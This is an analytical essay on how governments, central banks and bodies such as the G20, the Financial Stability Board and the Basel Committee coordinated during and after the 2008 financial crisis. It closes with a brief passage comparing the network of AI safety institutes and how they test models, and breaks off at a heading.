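When the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Washington on Friday 10 October, several Europeans began by blaming the US, but most of those present saw that the usual bland statement would not be enough. They published a five-point plan of action. Governments would prevent the failure of banks important to the whole system, get credit moving again, make sure banks could raise capital from public as well as private sources, keep deposit insurance strong, and revive the market for mortgage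 securities. They also promised to avoid measures that could harm other countries.

The plan specified no amounts, banks or deadlines, but most G7 countries had acted on it within four days.

| Date in 2008 | Measure | Who decided | Days since 9 August 2007 | Days since Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Irish guarantee | Irish government | 418 | 15 |
| 8 October | British capital, debt guarantees and loans | British government | 426 | 23 |
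| 10 October | G7 plan of action | Seven countries' finance ministers and central bank governors | 428 | 25 |
| 12 October | Euro-area plan for capital and debt guarantees | Euro-area leaders, with each country applying it at home | 430 | 27 |
| 14 October | US capital program and debt guarantees | US Treasury and bank regulators | 432 | 29 |

On Sunday 12 October, euro-area leaders essentially adopted the British approach. On Monday the British government took large stakes in Royal Bank of Scotland and in Lloyds and HBOS, which were merging. The same day Paulson and Bernanke met the heads of nine major American banks and persuaded all nine banks to accept government capital, including those that did not want it. If only the weak banks had taken the money, it would have marked them as weak. The Treasury announced the program on Tuesday, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC),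 which insures American deposits, agreed to guarantee new bank debt within limits.

The euro area clearly copied Britain, but it is less certain that the US did. Gordon Brown wrote that he had persuaded the Americans to put capital into their banks, while Bernanke wrote in his memoir that the Americans had been discussing it for some time. Both accounts could be true, since the US rescue law was broad enough to allow capital injections and the British plan showed that another government was willing to go first. Once Britain and the euro area had guaranteed their banks' debts, the US would also have had a reason to follow, because lenders could otherwise have preferred European banks. If so, the same pressure that had spread guarantees haphazardly after Ireland's announcement also helped spread this better plan.

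Truman thinks coordination magnified the effect of these measures. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Share prices rose only briefly that week and did not begin a lasting recovery until March 2009.

### Why rescues were harder than lending

On the FOMC's call of 29 September, after members had approved the larger swap lines, the Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, explained the sale of Wachovia to Citigroup. Citigroup would take the first $54 billion of losses on a $312 billion portfolio, and the FDIC would cover any losses beyond that. This arrangement required a legal exception that nobody had used before. The Fed's board, the FDIC and the Treasury secretary all had to agree to it, and the secretary had to consult the president. Although the rescue involved only one country, it needed more approvals than the swap lines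 with nine. The deal later collapsed, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia without the FDIC's help.

Most rescues needed an elected government, because taxpayers bear the loss if the state buys shares in a bank that fails or guarantees debts the bank can't repay. In a democracy, ministers and parliaments normally decide whether to take that risk, and they have to defend the decision to voters. Eighteen days after Lehman's bankruptcy, Congress gave the US Treasury the power to issue such guarantees.

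Officials also had to judge quickly whether a bank was worth saving. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he still did not know whether Lehman had been solvent. In August 2008 Patrick Parkinson, a Fed official, wanted details of Lehman's derivatives contracts so that he could plan for its failure, but New York Fed officials were very reluctant to request them because word of the request might frighten the market. He circulated a draft letter to Lehman in early September, too late to be of use. With the swap lines, the Fed had left judgments about individual banks to the foreign central banks.

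The hardest problem was that a rescue could move losses from one country to another. Truman defines coordination as an agreement that leaves each country better off, or at least no worse off, by its own judgment. The swap lines met that test, because the ECB got dollars and the Fed got calmer markets at home. A British guarantee of Lehman's trades would have protected the world's markets at the risk of British shareholders and taxpayers, while an American guarantee would have put the risk on American taxpayers. McCarthy and Geithner spoke several times that weekend. More conversation might have revealed the disagreement sooner, but it would not have decided who should bear the losses.

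The October plan got around this problem by having each country pay for its own banks. That made agreement possible within days and suited governments that could afford it. It did not help those that couldn't, such as Iceland, which agreed a loan with the IMF on 19 November. Rules on how to close a failing international bank and who should bear its losses came only after the crisis.

Truman sees the same feature as the main flaw in the euro-area plan. A government that borrows heavily to save its banks becomes a riskier borrower, so the price of its bonds falls. Its banks usually own many of those bonds, so they lose money again, and the government may have to borrow more. This loop contributed to the euro-area debt crisis that began in 2010. That November, Ireland, whose government had guaranteed its banks in a single night, had to ask the EU and the IMF for a rescue.

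## The G20 summits and the creation of the Financial Stability Board

The G7 and the euro area drew up the bank rescue plans of October 2008 without China, India, Brazil or the other large emerging economies. On 18 October the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, visited George W. Bush at Camp David to press for a wider summit. He wanted the G8 (the G7 and Russia) and a few other countries to meet in New York, to mark where the crisis had begun. According to Truman, Sarkozy also suggested leaving out finance officials, whom he blamed for the crisis. Bush had already decided to call a leaders' meeting after the US election in November.

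The G20 leaders met in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008, 61 days after Lehman failed and 464 days after money markets first seized up. They created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at their next meeting, in London on 1 and 2 April 2009, 199 days after Lehman failed and 602 days after the markets seized up.

### From Washington to London

Governments had discussed enlarging the G8 for years. They agreed on adding China, India and Brazil, but not on whom to add after that. The US avoided this disagreement by using the G20, whose finance ministers and central bank governors had been meeting since 1999. The G20's membership was already settled, and the ministers' and governors' deputies were used to preparing its meetings, so the leaders could meet four weeks after the talks at Camp David.

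The finance ministers settled one of the summit's results in advance when they met in São Paulo on 9 November and called on the Financial Stability Forum to admit more emerging economies. Mario Draghi, the forum's chairman and the head of Italy's central bank, agreed within days, as The Global Treasurer's *Financial Stability Forum Chairman Supports the G20 Call* (2008) reported. The leaders then put it more strongly, writing in the G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) that the forum "must expand urgently".

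The leaders also adopted a 47-item action plan, some of which drew on a dozen documents that the forum had already written. They set a deadline of 31 March 2009 for the urgent items and promised to meet again by 30 April. Parts of the plan dealt with gaps that had been obvious during the Lehman weekend. Every major international bank would have a supervisory college, a regular meeting of its supervisors from different countries. Regulators would also compile contact lists and, where appropriate, run simulations of a cross-border crisis. By the London summit, 28 colleges existed, and the leaders wanted the rest in place by June.

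They agreed less about the economy. Truman counts 101 words in the declaration about the crisis's origins in finance and 40 about economic policy, and he takes the length of the passage as a sign that the leaders still had no shared diagnosis. Word counts are crude evidence, but their governments did disagree openly over the following months. On 1 December Strauss-Kahn, the IMF's head, called for tax cuts and public spending worth 2% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. The US supported him, but most European governments did not want to go beyond automatic stabilizers, the fall in tax revenue and rise in benefit payments that happen in any recession without new decisions.

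Many governments preferred to concentrate on financial regulation. Barack Obama, who became president in January, decided to give regulation as much weight as economic stimulus at the London summit. Geithner, by then his Treasury secretary, published a plan for reforming American regulation a week before the summit. That probably made agreement easier, but a dispute over tax havens still nearly prevented it. France insisted on exposing the havens, China took this as criticism of Macau, and the negotiators had to agree on compromise wording.

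### What the leaders promised and what followed

The best-known result of the London summit was $1.1 trillion in new international financing, which the G20's *London Summit* (2009) breaks down into four main parts.

| Part of the total | Announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Member countries' credit lines to the IMF | $500 billion | The larger credit lines took effect in March 2011 |
| Special drawing rights | $250 billion | The IMF issued them in August 2009 |
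| Trade finance over two years | $250 billion | The figure counted the same money several times |
| Extra lending by development banks over two years | $100 billion | Lending in 2009–11 exceeded the 2005–07 average by a combined $126 billion |

Special drawing rights are a reserve asset that the IMF credits to its members, who can exchange them for dollars or other major currencies. Four weeks before the summit, Truman had proposed in the *Financial Times* that the IMF issue $250 billion of them, so he is describing the success of his own idea. US law determined the amount, because the administration could support the issue without asking Congress as long as the American share did not exceed the US quota. A country's quota sets its contribution to the IMF and most of its votes there.

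Gordon Brown lobbied other European leaders to support issuing new special drawing rights. While drafting the statement on the night of 1 April, their officials said they personally opposed the plan but had orders to accept it. The new rights took effect on 28 August, 148 days after the summit. The IMF distributes them in proportion to quotas, so most went to rich countries. Truman estimated that the poorest countries would get $17 billion and other emerging and developing economies $80 billion.

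The leaders also promised to complete a review of the quotas themselves by January 2011. They did, but the US did not take the steps needed to put the result into effect until December 2015, because this time Congress had to approve the American contribution.

The $250 billion trade finance figure counts the same money eight times. Exporters typically borrow for a few weeks or months, until their customers pay, and the leaders' advisers assumed that each loan would be repaid and lent again every 90 days for two years. About $31 billion in loans would then add up to $250 billion. The commitment was much smaller than it sounded, though it may still have reassured exporters.

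The leaders also announced a "concerted fiscal expansion" that would reach $5 trillion by the end of 2010. IMF staff later estimated that the combined budget balances of the G20 countries would change by $2.7 trillion in 2009. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap doesn't prove that governments spent less than they had promised. Governments had also never agreed on what to count. If the total includes automatic stabilizers, a deeper recession makes it larger even when no government decides to spend more.

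The effect of the pledge against protectionism is harder to judge. In Washington the leaders promised to raise no new barriers to trade or investment for 12 months, and in London they extended the promise to the end of 2010. World trade had fallen by almost 20% between April 2008 and January 2009, and many officials feared a repeat of the tariff increases of the 1930s. Truman acknowledges that governments adopted some protectionist measures, but far fewer than one would expect from past recessions. He cites the economists Chad Bown and Meredith Crowley, who credit the pledge and close monitoring by the World Trade Organization, the World Bank and independent researchers.

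That seems plausible, but most of these countries were already bound by trade agreements that had not existed in the 1930s, so the pledge may deserve only part of the credit. The leaders' other trade promise produced no deal. In November 2008 they said they would strive to agree that year on the outline of a deal in the Doha round, the long-running world trade talks, but in April 2009 they were still promising to complete the talks.

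### An enlarged forum under a new name

The Financial Stability Forum met in London on 11 and 12 March 2009, about four months after the Washington summit, and invited the 11 G20 countries that were not yet members to join. It also announced that Spain and the European Commission would join (Financial Stability Forum, 2009). Some of these countries had a weaker claim to membership than others. Truman thinks it was simpler to admit all of them than to let an argument about membership delay the London summit.

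Three weeks later, the leaders replaced the forum with the FSB, which had a broader mandate, a larger secretariat, new committees and a list of commitments for members. Draghi remained chairman and the secretariat stayed at the BIS in Basel. The Financial Stability Board (2009) published the details the same day.

Creating the FSB took 138 days from the Washington summit. The original forum had taken a little over six months, and a treaty would probably have taken much longer. The FSB needed no ratification because its members gave it no legal powers. They didn't write a charter until 25 September 2009, nearly six months after it had started work.

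The Basel Committee also expanded without a treaty. In March 2009 it invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia to join, and in June it added the five remaining G20 countries, along with Hong Kong and Singapore (Basel Committee, 2009).

This was fast for building an institution, but too late to help contain the crisis. Share prices had already reached their lowest point by the time the forum sent its invitations.

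### How the board decides

The FSB's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories, together with the ECB and the European Commission. Its members also include the IMF, the World Bank, the BIS, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and bodies that write standards, such as the Basel Committee.

The Board's plenary, in which all members meet, makes the decisions. Members send a central bank governor, the head of a regulator, a deputy finance minister or someone of similar rank. In 2009 they planned to meet twice a year and hold calls when needed. A smaller steering committee guides the work between meetings. Standing committees look for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinate supervision and monitor whether countries apply the agreed standards.

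Larger economies get more seats in the plenary but not more votes, because it decides by consensus. In practice, a proposal is unlikely to pass if one major member firmly opposes it. But consensus has an advantage for a body without legal powers, since officials who have accepted a standard may find it harder to ignore at home. When its members strengthened the Financial Stability Board in 2012, it recommended keeping consensus on policy questions and preserving "a collegial spirit of mutual trust".

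The Financial Stability Board's charter (2012) ends by stating that it creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB has since become a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, which gives it its own legal identity but no authority over its members. The BIS hosts it under a renewable five-year agreement, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. A notice in the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also states that its decisions are not binding.

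The FSB puts pressure on its members mainly through peer review. Members promise to apply international standards and to let other members examine how well they do it. The reviewers can use assessments by the IMF and the World Bank. The IMF made these assessments compulsory, at least every five years, for the 25 countries with major financial centers. The FSB reports periodically on how far members have kept their promises. A country that ignores an unfavorable review may be embarrassed, and investors may think less of its banks, but the FSB can't fine it.

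A Risk.net report on the London summit, *G-20 creates Financial Stability Board from FSF*, said the strength of the new board's mandate was unclear. It noted that the leaders had not mentioned "comply or explain", a rule that would make a country either follow a standard or publicly justify its refusal.

### Basel III in national law

The rules on bank capital are the best-known part of the reforms and a good test of this kind of pressure. The G20 leaders began the process in London with their *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), in which they asked the Basel Committee to review minimum capital levels and make recommendations in 2010. Some of the delay in raising the international minimum was deliberate, because the leaders wanted it to stay unchanged until the economic recovery was certain. A bank that has to raise its capital ratio during a recession may do so by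 lending less.

The committee published the new rules, known as Basel III, on 16 December 2010, within the leaders' deadline and 822 days after Lehman's failure. Truman considers the timetable impressively short.

The rules compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. For example, a bank with $100 billion in mortgages weighted at 50% and $100 billion in company loans weighted at 100% has risk-weighted assets of $150 billion. Basel II required it to have common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, of at least 2% of that amount, or $3 billion. Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%, or $10.5 billion. A bank may use the buffer in bad times, but it must then limit dividends and bonuses.

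The committee wanted countries to start applying the rules in January 2013 and to phase them in fully by 2019. The US and the EU, which then included the UK, both started a year late.

Compliance after that was mixed. By 2017 the FSB could report to the G20 that nearly all its jurisdictions had put the core capital rules into force, but much of the work on how to close a failing international bank remained unfinished. The Basel Committee runs its own peer reviews, in which assessors compare each member's law with the agreed text. In December 2014 they graded the American rules "largely compliant" and the EU's "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. One reason was that the EU exempted banks from holding capital against some of the risk in derivatives they sold to ordinary companies. The Committee published this finding, but the EU kept the exemption.

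A second package, which the committee completed in December 2017, has taken much longer. It deals mainly with how banks calculate their risk-weighted assets. Large banks could use their own models for this, and supervisors found that banks with similar loans could arrive at very different totals. Under the 2017 rules, the total a bank gets from its own models may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the bank in the example used a model that put its risk-weighted assets at $90 billion, instead of the standard method's $150 billion, it would have to use $108.75 billion.

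The committee set a start date of January 2022, but in March 2020 it postponed this by a year so that banks and supervisors could deal with the pandemic. None of the three major jurisdictions met the later date.

| Jurisdiction | First rules (agreed 2010, due January 2013) | Second package (agreed 2017, due January 2023 after one delay) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | January 2014 | Most of it since January 2025; trading rules postponed to January 2026, then to January 2027 |
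| UK | January 2014, under EU law | Planned for January 2025; postponed to July 2025, January 2026 and then January 2027 |
| US | January 2014 for the largest banks | Proposed in July 2023 and again in March 2026; still a proposal in July 2026 |

The delays in Europe were partly a response to those in the US. Banks in London, Paris and New York compete for the same trading business, and a bank that must hold more capital against its trades finds it harder to match a rival's prices. When British regulators postponed their rules in January 2025, they said they wanted to know more about American plans. The European Commission cited international competition when it delayed the trading rules. Each authority had a reason to wait for the others, even though all had agreed to the same standard.

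In 2023, American regulators at first proposed going further than the standard. They would have applied the new method to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, as Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains, and raised capital requirements significantly. The proposal failed because of opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Fed's own governors, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

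The regulators published a new version on 19 March 2026, more than eight years after the committee finished its work. It runs to over 1,500 pages and makes the new method compulsory mainly for the largest and most international banks. These banks would no longer have to calculate their requirements both by the standard method and with their own models.

This version would reduce the capital that American banks must hold, although the reform began because banks had too little capital. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the cut in required common equity at up to 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for regional banks and 7.8% for community banks. A cut doesn't necessarily breach the international agreement, because existing American rules are stricter than the Basel minimum in some respects.

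Only one Fed governor voted against the new proposals, and Mondaq expected the regulators to finalize them later in 2026. The public comment period ended on 18 June. On 21 July, more than seventeen years after the London summit, the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) still described them as proposals. The proposals also set no compliance date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) warned in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without one, banks' risk departments would struggle to get the resources to start preparing.

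## Why some decisions took hours and others took years

Three days after Lehman failed, the Fed opened a $40 billion swap line with the Bank of England. Both institutions also sit on the Basel Committee, whose new capital rules took more than five years to take effect. The table shows the number of days to each decision or its announcement.

| Decision | What set it off | Decided or announced | In effect | Days from 9 August 2007 | Days from Lehman |
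|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First swap lines | Money markets seize up, 9 August 2007 | 12 December 2007 | Auctions later that month | 125 | – |
| British waiver for Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades | Lehman close to collapse, 12–14 September 2008 | Refused 14 September 2008 | Never | 402 | – |
| First expansion of the swap lines after Lehman | Lehman's bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 18 September 2008 | Same day | 406 | 3 |
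| Swap limits of $620 billion | Bank failures of 27–28 September 2008 | 29 September 2008 | Same day | 417 | 14 |
| Irish bank guarantee | Anglo Irish Bank short of cash, 29 September 2008 | 30 September 2008 | Same day | 418 | 15 |
| Joint rate cut | Trichet's remarks of 2 October 2008 | 8 October 2008 | Same day; ECB's main rate on 15 October | 426 | 23 |
| G7 plan for banks | Bank failures across Europe and the US | 10 October 2008 | 12–14 October 2008 | 428 | 25 |
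| Swap lines for four emerging economies | Mexico's request, October 2008 | 28 October 2008 | Announced 29 October | 446 | 43 |
| Financial Stability Board | Washington summit, 15 November 2008 | 2 April 2009 | Same day; charter in September | 602 | 199 |
| Basel III | London summit, 2 April 2009 | 16 December 2010 | January 2014 in the US and EU | 1,225 | 822 |

The swap lines took effect soon after they were agreed, while Basel III took about three more years. The IMF issued the special drawing rights 148 days after the G20 leaders announced them in London.

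A fast decision wasn't necessarily a good one. Ireland's government guaranteed its banks overnight, and Darling turned down the American appeal over Lehman within hours.

### Seven possible causes

A cause isn't necessary for speed if any decision was fast without it, and it isn't sufficient if any decision was slow with it. The entries below are judgments, and a reasonable reader could disagree with a few of them.

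| Possible cause | First swap lines | Swap lines after Lehman | Joint rate cut | Bank plans of October 2008 | Lehman guarantee | Basel III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority already held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed | No |
| Instrument already designed | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Money that needed no parliament | Yes | Yes | None needed | Mostly no | Disputed | None needed |
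| Shared diagnosis | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aligned interests | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trust between officials | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| One actor able to supply what all lacked | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Legal authority seems close to necessary for a fast decision. The Fed's reading of its own powers was open to challenge, but nobody who could have stopped the swap lines tried to. Every central bank in the joint rate cut already had the power to set its own interest rate. Even the bank rescues sped up once the legal power existed. Congress passed the American rescue law on 3 October, and the Treasury announced its capital program 11 days later. The Financial Stability Board needed no new law because its members gave it no power over anyone. But legal authority did not guarantee speed, since the Fed had the same authority over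 swap lines in September 2007 as a year later, and the first lines still took 125 days.

Decisions were also faster when a suitable instrument already existed. The swap contract dated from 1962, and changing interest rates is routine for a central bank. Britain's bank plan of 8 October gave the euro area a model that it adopted four days later. The Basel Committee, by contrast, had to write its rules, and it published them 623 days after the G20 leaders asked for a review. Having a model was not enough during the Lehman weekend. The negotiators had the example of JPMorgan's guarantee for Bear Stearns six months earlier, but nobody was willing to give a similar one.

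Central banks had an obvious advantage because they could provide money without a parliamentary vote. Sahasrabuddhe argues in *Bankers' Trust* that governments found large rescue packages hard to justify, and would have needed weeks to arrange them even without political opposition. Consistent with this, Congress took 18 days after Lehman's failure to approve $700 billion, after first rejecting it. It approved the American part of the changes agreed in the IMF's quota review about five years after the review. But Basel III needed no public money and was the slowest case in the table. Its costs fell on banks and their shareholders, who could lobby their own governments for relief.

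Truman puts more weight on the missing diagnosis, and thinks the delay it caused made the damage worse everywhere. This fits the events better than the milder account by the political scientist Daniel Drezner. *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (Drezner, 2012) describes the major central banks as cutting rates slowly from the autumn of 2007, then fast and together a year later. But the ECB was raising its rate in July 2008, so the delay was more than a difference of pace.

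Still, central banks didn't need a very complete diagnosis to act. Sahasrabuddhe found that even the governors who worked most closely together did not agree on what had caused the crisis or how to end it. They could agree that banks were short of dollars without agreeing on why. The FOMC approved the swap lines even though Bernanke and Lacker never settled whether the markets lacked cash or feared losses. By contrast, most governments accepted by 2010 that banks had held too little capital, but many of them adopted the Basel III rules late or only in part.

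Aligned interests most clearly distinguish the fast cases from the others. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that the parties' interests matched is that they reached an agreement, and Truman's definition of coordination builds in that circularity. For the swap lines, there is independent evidence, because Bernanke told the FOMC that Europe's dollar problems were spreading to the US nearly three months before the ECB accepted a line. Interests could also change. In October 2008, governments aligned theirs by having each country pay for its own banks.

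The case for trust rests partly on older history. Sahasrabuddhe describes a swap line between the New York Fed and the Bank of England that stalled in the 1960s because Roy Bridge, who handled foreign currencies in London, didn't yet trust Charles Coombs. She also cites the economic historian Barry Eichengreen on Benjamin Strong, who headed the New York Fed and worked closely with the Bank of England's governor. Strong died in 1928, and his successor had no such relationships when the Depression came. In her account, trust works best if the governors can sway their colleagues, act in secret and see themselves as apolitical. But Bernanke and Trichet were on good terms in 2007 and still didn't reach a deal quickly, and in March 2020 nine swap lines reopened within days under new governors.

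The last possible explanation for the fast decisions is that a single institution could supply what was needed. Only the Fed could create dollars, so it could open each swap line by agreement with one other central bank, and no third country had a veto. The joint rate cut was also fast, even though no single central bank could deliver it. But the Lehman weekend suggests what can happen when more than one party could provide support. The British wanted an American guarantee, the Americans wanted a British one, and Lehman failed before either government gave one.

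Fear is an alternative to all seven explanations. Nearly all the quick decisions came during the panic of September and October 2008, while the first swap lines dated from a calmer period when waiting seemed safe. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because the officials negotiating over Lehman were also afraid and still failed to arrange a rescue. But it may explain why officials used the same powers and contracts so much faster the second time.

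### What so few cases cannot establish

Central banks have authority, a ready instrument and money they can use without a vote, so these cases can't show which of the three mattered most. A case in which officials trusted each other and wanted the same thing but lacked the legal power to do it would help. The closest is a domestic one from the summer of 2008, when American officials could not get the power to close a failing investment bank.

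The cases are also not independent. Five of the ten decisions in the first table came within three weeks of Lehman's failure or soon after that, many involved the same half-dozen people, and each made the next easier. Anyone who assigns causes today already knows the outcomes, so they may see aligned interests wherever a deal succeeded. Failures are harder to count, because joint measures that nobody proposed don't appear in any transcript.

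The evidence shows the order of events more clearly than their causes. The FOMC's transcripts show that officials had the authority, the contract and the money but were waiting for the ECB to agree. So those three things don't guarantee speed, though the transcripts don't establish how much each contributes.

### Slaughter and Verdier on what networks can do

Scholars were debating the strength of such networks before the crisis. In *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy*, Slaughter (2003) pointed out that bodies such as the Basel Committee have no founding treaty or legal personality, but she thought they could do much of the work of a world government.

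In *A New World Order*, Slaughter explains that officials in a network have only soft power over one another, meaning that they can persuade but not give orders. At home they have hard power, because they can make rules, enforce them or spend money. Members of a network therefore persuade each other to take a course of action, and each then carries it out under national law. The joint rate cut worked almost exactly this way. The governors agreed on the telephone, and each central bank's own committee then voted.

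She also expects networks to discipline their members, because officials in a small group that meets often care about their reputations and gradually absorb common standards. Her main example is the Basel Committee, whose founders limited each country to two representatives and whose members freely pressured one another.

The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier uses the same committee to argue the opposite in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a summary of his own article for the international law blog Opinio Juris. Regulators answer to domestic politicians, courts and industries, he argues, so they can't pursue the best global policy for its own sake. When a proposed standard would burden one country more than another, diplomats can offer a concession on another subject, but a bank supervisor who controls only bank supervision has nothing else to trade. The network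 then tends to weaken the standard or adopt whatever its most powerful members want. Once the standard exists, each regulator comes under pressure to relax it for local firms, and the network has few ways to stop this.

Verdier accepts that regulatory networks work where interests converge. Regulators of the big securities markets help each other pursue fraud, and competition authorities have reduced conflicts between their procedures for reviewing mergers. The Basel Committee's first capital rules raised capital levels worldwide in the early 1990s. Banks then won looser treatment from their national regulators and, in his view, largely drove the design of Basel II. *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks by listing their achievements, including bank capital standards, accounting standards and the mutual recognition of drug regulation.

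The disagreement is about whether professional ties can change what regulators want. Slaughter concedes that nobody can systematically support her claims about the effects of networks, because networks differ so much, and that she can only generalize from clusters of examples. She finds it hard to imagine regulators expelling one of their own, even for corruption or incompetence. The research she cites on group discussion finds that people reveal what they really want mainly when their interests don't conflict.

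Basel III is a fair test of Verdier's argument because he wrote in April 2009, before it existed. Nearly all the Financial Stability Board's members put the core rules into force without being legally obliged to, which he might not have predicted. But the EU kept its exemption for derivatives despite its peers' criticism, and the later rules were delayed as each jurisdiction watched the others. His distinction also fits the crisis cases well, since the swap lines and the rate cut served interests that had converged, while the Lehman guarantee broke down over who would bear the loss.

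Verdier's account fits one feature of the swap lines less well. In that account, regulators can only agree on standards and hope that others will follow them. The Fed could credit dollars to an account the same day, so its partners didn't have to rely as much on its future good behavior.

### The system or the Fed

*The System Worked* (Drezner 2014) makes the best-known case that international institutions performed well. It compares the crisis with the Great Depression. World trade at first fell more than twice as steeply as it had after the crash of 1929, but four years later it was more than 5% above its earlier level. Four years after 1929, it was still down by 25%. Industrial output was 10% higher after four years, compared with a fall of about a third in the Depression. Boston Review, which partly agreed with Drezner's later book on the subject, noted that he had been among the pessimists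 in 2008.

Daniel Drezner's "The System Worked" looks at what international institutions did as well as at the recovery, because the recovery alone doesn't prove that they caused it. It cites the central banks' swap lines and joint rate cut, and more than $140 billion in IMF loan arrangements for 17 countries in the ten months after September 2008. It also points out that the Basel Committee negotiated Basel III in two years, compared with more than six for Basel II. It concludes that global governance was "good enough".

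Drezner carefully addresses the weakest point in this argument, that governments might have done the same things without any summit because they already wanted to. He looks for reforms that reduced some members' influence, such as the admission of emerging economies to bodies that the G7 had dominated. Members are unlikely to have wanted a reform that took power from them, so he treats its adoption as a sign of real coordination. That inference is reasonable, but those reforms came after the worst of the panic, so they help little in explaining why some decisions in the autumn of 2008 were fast.

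The political economist Eric Helleiner gives more credit to the Fed's own actions than to the G20. Sahasrabuddhe cites him for the narrower point that the G20 did little to help the IMF meet demand for its loans at the worst of the crisis. The timing supports Helleiner's view. When the G20 leaders first met, 61 days after Lehman's failure, the Fed had already removed the caps on its main swap lines, and governments had begun putting capital into their banks. The amounts also support his view, since drawings on the swap lines peaked at more than four times the IMF's $140 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to the IMF, which dealt with countries such as Pakistan and Ukraine that had no Fed line.

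The G20 more plausibly deserves credit for some of what followed. Germany's finance minister denounced "crass Keynesianism" in December 2008, but in 2009 Germany enacted the third-largest stimulus in the world. Drezner attributes the change to pressure from economists and other G20 members, though a severe recession at home could also have caused it.

Much of this disagreement is about how to classify the swap lines. Drezner's definition of global economic governance includes informal arrangements, so the swap lines count as a success for the system. Anyone who sees them as American policy, made by an American committee under American law, would count them against it. Drezner tentatively suggests that US power, which had been underestimated, was one reason the system worked, and this brings him fairly close to Helleiner. Sahasrabuddhe credits a handful of governors rather than the system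 or the US as such.

American officials have done little to settle the matter. Truman complains that Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson gave international coordination two paragraphs in their 129-page analysis of the crisis. He and Drezner also use different starting dates. Drezner is most confident about the autumn of 2008, while Truman counts from August 2007 and sees almost two years of failure before the London summit. From either date, the central banks did better than the governments.

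### Speed and democratic control

On the morning of 29 September 2008, ten members of the FOMC approved $620 billion in swap lines after a short discussion. That afternoon the House of Representatives, whose members had heard from many angry voters, rejected a $700 billion rescue. The Fed was faster largely because it didn't need Congress to approve the swap lines.

Critics of government networks had long objected to this kind of arrangement. *Disaggregated Sovereignty* (Slaughter, 2004) describes their objections and then answers them. One critic, Antonio Perez, accused networks of "Platonic Guardianship", or rule by an enlightened few. The worry is that central bankers who spend years together come to treat political choices as technical ones. Another critic, Sol Picciotto, thought the informality and confidentiality that officials like about networks deprive them of legitimacy.

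The swap lines involved plainly political choices about which countries to help. The Fed blacked out the names of other applicants in its transcript, so the public can't check whether it treated them consistently. Slaughter's own standard would require a network to publish clear criteria for taking part and apply them fairly, and the Fed only partly met it.

She begins her defense by pointing out that elected politicians appoint these officials, who remain answerable at home, unlike the companies and campaign groups that also try to shape global rules. She proposes that governments treat international work as a normal part of an official's job, so that legislators can hold officials to account for it. She also wants networks to publish what they are doing in one accessible place, and legislators to form their own networks to keep watch. She acknowledges that openness has a drawback, because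 well-organized lobbies are often the first to use it.

These remedies suit a committee that spends years writing a standard. They would have been much harder to apply to the joint rate cut, which depended on keeping the date and size secret for four days. A legislature can realistically control emergency action either beforehand, through mandates, limits and expiry dates, or afterwards, through disclosure and inquiry. The Fed's swap lines had expiry dates, and the Fed announced each new limit. But Congress had never explicitly authorized the lines, and the delegation of 16 September 2008 set no ceiling on the amount.

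Defenders can also point out that foreign central banks repaid every dollar, but this supports them less than it seems to, because a risky decision can turn out well. Ireland's guarantee is a better argument, because elected ministers made that decision overnight with poor information about the banks. Their democratic authority made it legitimate, but they still had no time to deliberate.

Truman thinks the scale of the measures led to lasting political distrust and recrimination, which could make a joint response harder to repeat. In 2010 Congress narrowed the emergency lending power that the Fed had used for Bear Stearns, but did not similarly restrict the swap lines.

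## The international network of AI safety institutes

The central banks' network was decades old by 2008, and its members had legal powers they could use immediately. The first AI safety institutes date from November 2023. Their international network first met a year later and has since worked mostly on how to test AI models, which makes it more like the Basel Committee than like the central banks that shared swap lines.

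### What an institute does

*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, published by a Washington think tank (CSIS 2024), describes three jobs for the institutes: researching the risks of the most advanced AI, testing models with the companies that develop them, and writing guidance for industry and government.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a company's computers. The developer gives the institute access, preferably before releasing the model. The testers build practice networks, decide which tools the model may use and how long it may work, and count how many tasks it completes. If it completes 30 of 50, it scores 60%, but with so few tasks its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If a second institute scored the same model at 70% on 50 similar tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

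The second institute might also have worked harder to get the model's best performance, which testers call elicitation. A model often does better with clearer instructions, extra attempts or more suitable tools. Before an institute relies on a foreign institute's result, it has to know how much elicitation went into it.

Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024) summarizes Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest's comparison of the early institutes. They found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were technical government bodies with very little regulatory authority. This may have spared them some bureaucracy, but they needed good relations with AI companies to get access to models. Critics worried that such close ties would make the institutes less impartial.

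### From Bletchley to San Diego

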